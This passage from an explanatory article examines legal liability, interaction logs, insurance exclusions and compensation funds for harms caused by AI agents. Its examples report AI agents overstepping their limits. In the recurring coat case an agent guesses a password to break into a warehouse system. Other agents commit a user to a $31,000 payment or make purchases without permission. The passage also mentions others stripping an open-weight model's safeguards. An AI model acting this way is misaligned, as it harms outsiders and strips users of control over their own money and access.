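The startup looks like the cheapest avoider if its changes caused the break-in, because it could have tested them. Whether they did is easier to investigate with an open-weight model than with one that only the developer can run. An expert could give the original and modified versions the same task many times. If the original guesses a password in 2 out of 1,000 attempts and the modified version does so in 80, the changes account for about 78 of every 80 break-ins. If both versions do so in 80, the problem came from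 the original model.

The original developer might still deserve some of the blame if it knew how easily others could remove the safeguards. Suppose a jury assigns 10% of the fault for a $1 billion loss to the developer and 90% to the startup, which has no money. The developer would owe $100 million under several liability, but the whole $1 billion under joint and several liability. A company deciding whether to publish a model would have to take the risk of owing the full amount seriously, even if it expected juries to treat it fairly.

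a16z argues that its presumption against users would encourage open releases, because developers would no longer fear paying for other people's misuse. It probably would. But the people who modify open-weight models are often small companies or anonymous individuals, so many victims would have nobody to collect from. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability makes the opposite choice, keeping the original developer liable for some catastrophes that modified versions cause.

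### Using interaction logs as evidence

Courts need good evidence to assign percentages of fault accurately. Yao proposes that they rely mainly on the interaction log, a time-stamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's messages and steps, and any approvals. In one of the article's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay about $31,000 for a sponsorship. The log could show whether he had approved the payment or even had a chance to refuse it.

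Yao would have courts ask four questions about the harmful step. In the coat case, the answers might be:

| Question | Likely answer |
| --- | --- |
| Did a person set an objective? | Yes, to get the coat by Friday |
| Does a chain of smaller goals connect it to the harmful step? | Yes: find a coat, enter the stock system, reserve it |
| Did the step fall within the agent's permissions? | Probably not, since it had to guess a password |
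| Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking? | Yes, one that affected an outsider |

The break-in was therefore an unauthorised way of doing an authorised task. Yao compares the customer to someone who hires an independent contractor and chooses the goal but not the method, so liability would fall on the developer or deployer that failed to restrict the agent. If the agent had instead copied the warehouse firm's customer list for reasons unconnected with the coat, Yao would treat this as "autonomous drift" and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

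The questions are useful for deciding when to excuse the user. They are less useful for dividing the loss between the AI company and the retailer, where most of the money is at stake. Yao would examine whether either could have added spending limits, restricted permissions or confirmation steps, but in the coat case both could have done so.

A company might also lose or delete a damaging log. Yao suggests that courts could then assume the missing records would have counted against the company that controlled them, or require that company to disprove fault. In the Tesla case, Electrek reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims did not exist.

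Logs could also make the compromise in De Chiara and colleagues' model more practical, since they would record whether the operator checked the AI's recommendation. But a log that shows a clerk clicking "approve" doesn't prove that the clerk read anything. The records would also be split between the companies involved. Keeping them for years would be expensive and would preserve many private customer messages. A retailer that deleted its logs after 30 days to protect customers' privacy could lose a case because it deleted them, unless the law said how long it had to keep them.

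## Insurance and compensation funds

Liability alone gives a developer too little reason to prevent a disaster far larger than its assets, and the victims would recover only part of their losses. Compulsory insurance can help with both problems if insurers charge careless developers more. A compensation fund can pay victims without deciding who was at fault, but it may do less to prevent harm.

### A developer that can't pay for the harm

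Suppose a disaster would cause $1 billion in harm, and a $2 million safeguard would cut its chance from 1% to 0.5%. The developer is strictly liable but has only $200 million in assets. Its expected liability is 1% of $200 million, or $2 million, without the safeguard and $1 million with it. The developer would spend $2 million to save $1 million, so it skips the safeguard, even though it would prevent $5 million in expected harm.

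Now suppose the law requires insurance for the full $1 billion, and the premium equals the expected loss. (Real premiums also cover the insurer's costs and profit.) The table uses the project that earns $3 million after paying for the safeguard, or $5 million without it. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit before liability | 5 | 3 |
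| Expected liability if uninsured | 2 | 1 |
| **Left if uninsured** | **3** | **2** |
| Premium for full insurance | 10 | 5 |
| **Left if insured** | **−5** | **−2** |

The uninsured developer goes ahead without the safeguard and expects to keep $3 million. The insured developer would lose money with or without the safeguard, so it cancels the project. If the project earned $5 million more, the insured developer would buy the safeguard and go ahead, because that would leave it with $3 million instead of nothing.

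This works only if the premium depends on the risk. If the insurer charged $7.5 million either way, the safeguard would save the developer nothing, and the developer would have less reason to be careful than without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard.

Insurers can reduce moral hazard by inspecting their clients, setting safety conditions, refusing to cover careless companies and making clients bear part of each loss. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that these measures can outweigh moral hazard, especially for catastrophes. But competing insurers may underprice risks to win business. Trout therefore recommends a narrow insurance requirement that encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders), to cover the major developers for catastrophes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC),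 which sells AI insurance, but states that AIUC did not fund the research.

Trout would also stop developers from relying on captives, subsidiaries that companies use to insure themselves. A captive holding only the developer's own $200 million would change nothing in the example. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly both explored captives, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

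The record of cyber insurance is a reason to doubt that insurers would make AI safer. According to CSIS, a 2025 study by law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage and did little to make their clients more secure. A single AI insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but the government would probably have to regulate its prices.

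### AI exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so insurers often covered AI losses without planning to. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). An AIUC report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from silent coverage. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

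Insurers are now deciding what to exclude. The Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

| Form | Harm it excludes if it arises from generative AI |
| --- | --- |
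| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of the policy for products and completed work |

Lyons notes that CG 40 47 defines generative AI broadly, as a trained model that can create content or responses, including text and code. This definition would cover nearly every chatbot and AI agent.

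The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for policies covering professional mistakes and claims against directors. CSIS reports that it applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under a literal reading, a business could lose its coverage because someone wrongly accused it of using AI.

More than 60 insurers asked state regulators in 2026 to approve AI exclusions, and regulators have reportedly granted over 80% of such requests. But insurers with approval don't have to use the exclusions, and those that do may lose customers to those that don't. AIG said it had no current plans to use the one it filed. Joe Lam, who helped write the three standard forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

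CSIS warns that widespread exclusions could slow the adoption of AI because many businesses won't take on risks they can't insure. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, funded the CSIS report, which recommends licensing the verifiers. The report also cites the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who are less worried. They note that insurers already pay some AI claims under ordinary policies and expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyber insurance.

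### Cyber policies and specialist AI insurance

In the coat case, a general liability policy might not help the retailer even without an AI exclusion, because these policies usually don't count electronic data as property. A cyber policy looks more promising. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. But most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as unauthorised access. An agent can cause a loss while using access that its owner gave it, and some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event.

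The warehouse firm's own cyber policy probably fits better, since an outsider broke into its system with a guessed password. Its insurer might pay for the repairs and lost orders, then sue the retailer or the AI company to recover the money.

Businesses can also buy specialist AI insurance. Munich Re pays if a system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla AI covers risks including underperformance and false outputs, up to $25 million per client, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use services such as ChatGPT, so the retailer in the coat case would probably not qualify.

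These limits are small for a frontier developer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks. In the $1 billion example, OpenAI would have to pay the other $700 million itself. So a law requiring insurance for the full loss might be impossible to obey at present, at least for a developer that needed a single policy to cover every kind of AI risk.

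### Losses with no history, or all at once

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but AI has produced few claims so far, and their sizes vary enormously. CSIS compares the C$812 that Air Canada owed over its chatbot with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These were very different kinds of claim, so an insurer could learn little about either from their average.

Losses that hit many clients at once are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000.

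| | Each retailer's loss is independent | All the retailers use one model and fail together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average yearly cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost in most years | $8–12 million | $0 |
| Cost in a very bad year | Perhaps $13 million | $1 billion |

The average cost is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs access to $1 billion to be sure of paying its clients. It would have to charge much more than $10 million a year to make holding that much capital worthwhile. The insurer would also find it difficult to tell from past claims which case applied, because 20 years without a loss would be unsurprising in the second.

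An executive at Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, told Reuters that some cyber insurers are discussing exclusions for this kind of event. Insurers could also limit how many clients using the same model they cover, but because there are only a few leading models, that would quickly limit their sales.

GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI coverage in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinated on matters such as incident data, safety standards and monitoring. It suggests that developers might need a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money if a disaster happens) or government support to cover the worst catastrophes.

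### Three existing compensation schemes

No-fault compensation pays victims without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. New Zealand's accident scheme and the US vaccine injury programme work this way. The Price-Anderson Act, which covers US nuclear accidents, is closer to compulsory insurance with a cap on liability.

| | Price-Anderson Act | US vaccine programme | New Zealand accident scheme |
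| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays in | Nuclear plant owners | Vaccine makers, through a tax on each dose | Employers, workers, vehicle owners and taxpayers |
| What a claimant must show | Harm from a nuclear accident, and sometimes fault | A listed injury soon enough after a vaccine, or proof that the vaccine caused it | An accidental injury or another injury the scheme covers |
| Cap | More than $16 billion per accident | $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death | 80% of lost earnings up to a weekly maximum, and limited lump sums |
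| Right to sue | Kept, but the cap applies | Limited: claimants must use the programme first | Mostly removed for covered injuries |

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that each site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every plant owner in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, with a possible 5% surcharge. If that is not enough, Congress decides whether to provide more. A $1 billion accident would therefore cost insurers $500 million and plant owners about $5.3 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme.

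Victims of a US nuclear accident can sue under state law, so they may have to prove negligence. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declares an accident extraordinary, the nuclear companies give up defences based on fault, but the NRC didn't make this declaration after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Ordinary US liability and property policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson Act covers them. An exclusion does much less harm when another scheme covers the excluded losses, and no scheme yet does this for AI.

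**Vaccine injuries.** The vaccine programme's official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If the claimant's injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant has to prove causation, but doesn't have to prove a defect or carelessness. The programme's caps on compensation don't apply to medical costs or lost earnings. Someone who rejects the programme's decision can usually sue the manufacturer, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that federal law bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

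**Accidents in New Zealand.** Since 1974 New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries, including injuries from medical treatment, regardless of who caused them. In return, victims can't sue for compensation for covered injuries, though they can still seek exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct. If a surgical robot injured a patient, the scheme could pay without investigating whether the AI, the surgeon or the hospital was to blame. But it doesn't cover property damage or lost business, so the warehouse firm would get nothing. It also restricts payments for deliberately self-inflicted injuries, so it might do little for the teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to attempt suicide.

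### Proposals for AI

Americans for Responsible Innovation's 2025 report on AI agents compares three approaches and suggests combining them. The "stick" is tort liability. The "carrot" is market-based governance, in which developers accept audits or transparency rules in exchange for immunity. The "net" is no-fault compensation for victims.

The report recommends starting no-fault compensation with a narrow trial. A fund could, for example, repay people whose AI agents made unauthorised purchases above a minimum amount. These purchases suit a trial because bank records can show the loss, and few people would sue over a small one. However, a high minimum would exclude many of the victims who have no other practical remedy, because their losses are small. OpenAI's Operator agent, for instance, spent $31.43 on eggs without its user's permission.

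Participation in a compensation fund would probably have to be compulsory. Suppose three developers expect to cause $1 million, $5 million and $12 million of losses a year, and a voluntary fund charges each $6 million. The two safer companies would save money by leaving, and the riskiest would then have to cover its own losses.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of the nuclear model for catastrophes. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that even a capped rule improves incentives if the cap is well above what the developer owns. In the $1 billion example, insurance up to a $500 million cap would make the safeguard worth $2.5 million to the developer, enough to justify its cost. But with the safeguard, the developer would pay a premium of only $2.5 million, so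 it would still pursue a project that earns $3 million and imposes $5 million of expected losses. Victims would also recover only half their losses unless the government paid the rest.

CSIS describes a proposal to cover AI losses first with about $500 million of private coverage, then with a shared industry fund in the low tens of billions, and then with support from the federal government. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the federal layer now but wait for better data on losses before setting it up.

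If five developers split the second layer equally, each would owe $100 million in the $1 billion example. The safeguard would save the developer $2.5 million in premiums and $0.5 million in expected contributions. Its four rivals would together save $2 million, so they would have a reason to insist on the safeguard. Something similar happened in the nuclear industry. Trout notes that the industry's self-regulatory body inspects plants and once got a utility's chief executive fired by sharing warnings that had been ignored with the board and the regulator.

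A large fund could be much harder for five AI developers to afford than it is for the owners of 95 reactors. For a $20 billion fund, each developer could owe $4 billion. The nuclear scheme is also designed for an accident at a known site, whereas a faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses in different places.

### Would developers still be careful?

If a fund paid all the victims and charged developers a flat fee, a developer would save nothing by buying the $2 million safeguard. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether no-fault car insurance, which some US states use, leads to more fatal crashes. But drivers also risk their own lives, which gives them a reason for caution that an AI developer may lack.

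One solution is for the fund to pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, as the US oil spill fund does. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests this to preserve deterrence. It works if the developer can pay. If the developer has only $200 million, the fund can recover no more than that, and the safeguard is again worth only $1 million to the developer. So a fund for large disasters also needs either contributions based on each developer's risk or compulsory insurance.

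The fund's managers would then have the same pricing problem as private insurers. A government could require developers to report incidents. These reports would help the managers price common losses, such as unauthorised purchases, but would help less with rare disasters, for which contributions would have to depend on inspections and expert judgement.

### Deciding what counts as an AI injury

New Zealand doesn't need to define an AI injury because its compensation scheme covers nearly all accidental injuries. A fund only for AI would need a definition. The break-in at the warehouse firm would be fairly easy to classify if the retailer kept a log. A wrong diagnosis would be much harder to classify if the doctor read an AI system's advice, then examined the patient and agreed with it.

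A table of harms like the vaccine programme's would make some decisions easier. It might list unauthorised payments, deleted files and false statements about named people. But AI systems change every few months and do many different things, so researchers can't easily study their harms as they do a vaccine's, by comparing illness rates among people who did and didn't get it. The table would usually be out of date for the newest kinds of harm.

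Disputes about definitions can take years when a lot of money is at stake. CSIS cites the drug company Merck, which argued with insurers for years over whether a war exclusion applied to a 2017 cyberattack. The dispute involved about $1.4 billion and ended in a settlement in January 2024. Differing definitions could also lead both an insurer and the compensation fund to refuse an AI victim's claim, the insurer because a business had used AI and the fund because AI hadn't caused the harm.

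### Who sets the caps, and how quickly victims get paid

Developers have an interest in a low cap on damages. The investor a16z cites the vaccine programme as a model for limits on AI damages, but a16z's principles don't include a fund like the programme's, which pays people who can't prove fault. Without such a fund, a cap would only move losses from companies to victims.

A fixed cap on compensation favours companies more as prices rise, even if they stop lobbying. Congress set the vaccine programme's $250,000 caps in the 1980s and has apparently never raised them, so inflation has reduced their value by about two-thirds. Congress could avoid this by linking an AI cap to inflation and requiring a review every few years, although companies could also lobby over the review.

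No-fault schemes aren't always quick. New Zealand's scheme has to decide straightforward claims within 21 days, but the US Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most vaccine claims filed since 1999 had taken multiple years, often because it was unclear whether the vaccine had caused the injury. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, insurers gave families evacuated during the Three Mile Island accident money for living expenses at the time, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. But the last of the lawsuits didn't end until 2003, 24 years after the accident.

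An AI fund could make similar emergency payments while investigators worked out the cause. A business that couldn't take orders because an agent had corrupted its database might need $20,000 this week more than $100,000 in three years. The fund would lose some money on claims that turned out to have nothing to do with AI, but it could limit those losses by capping the payments.
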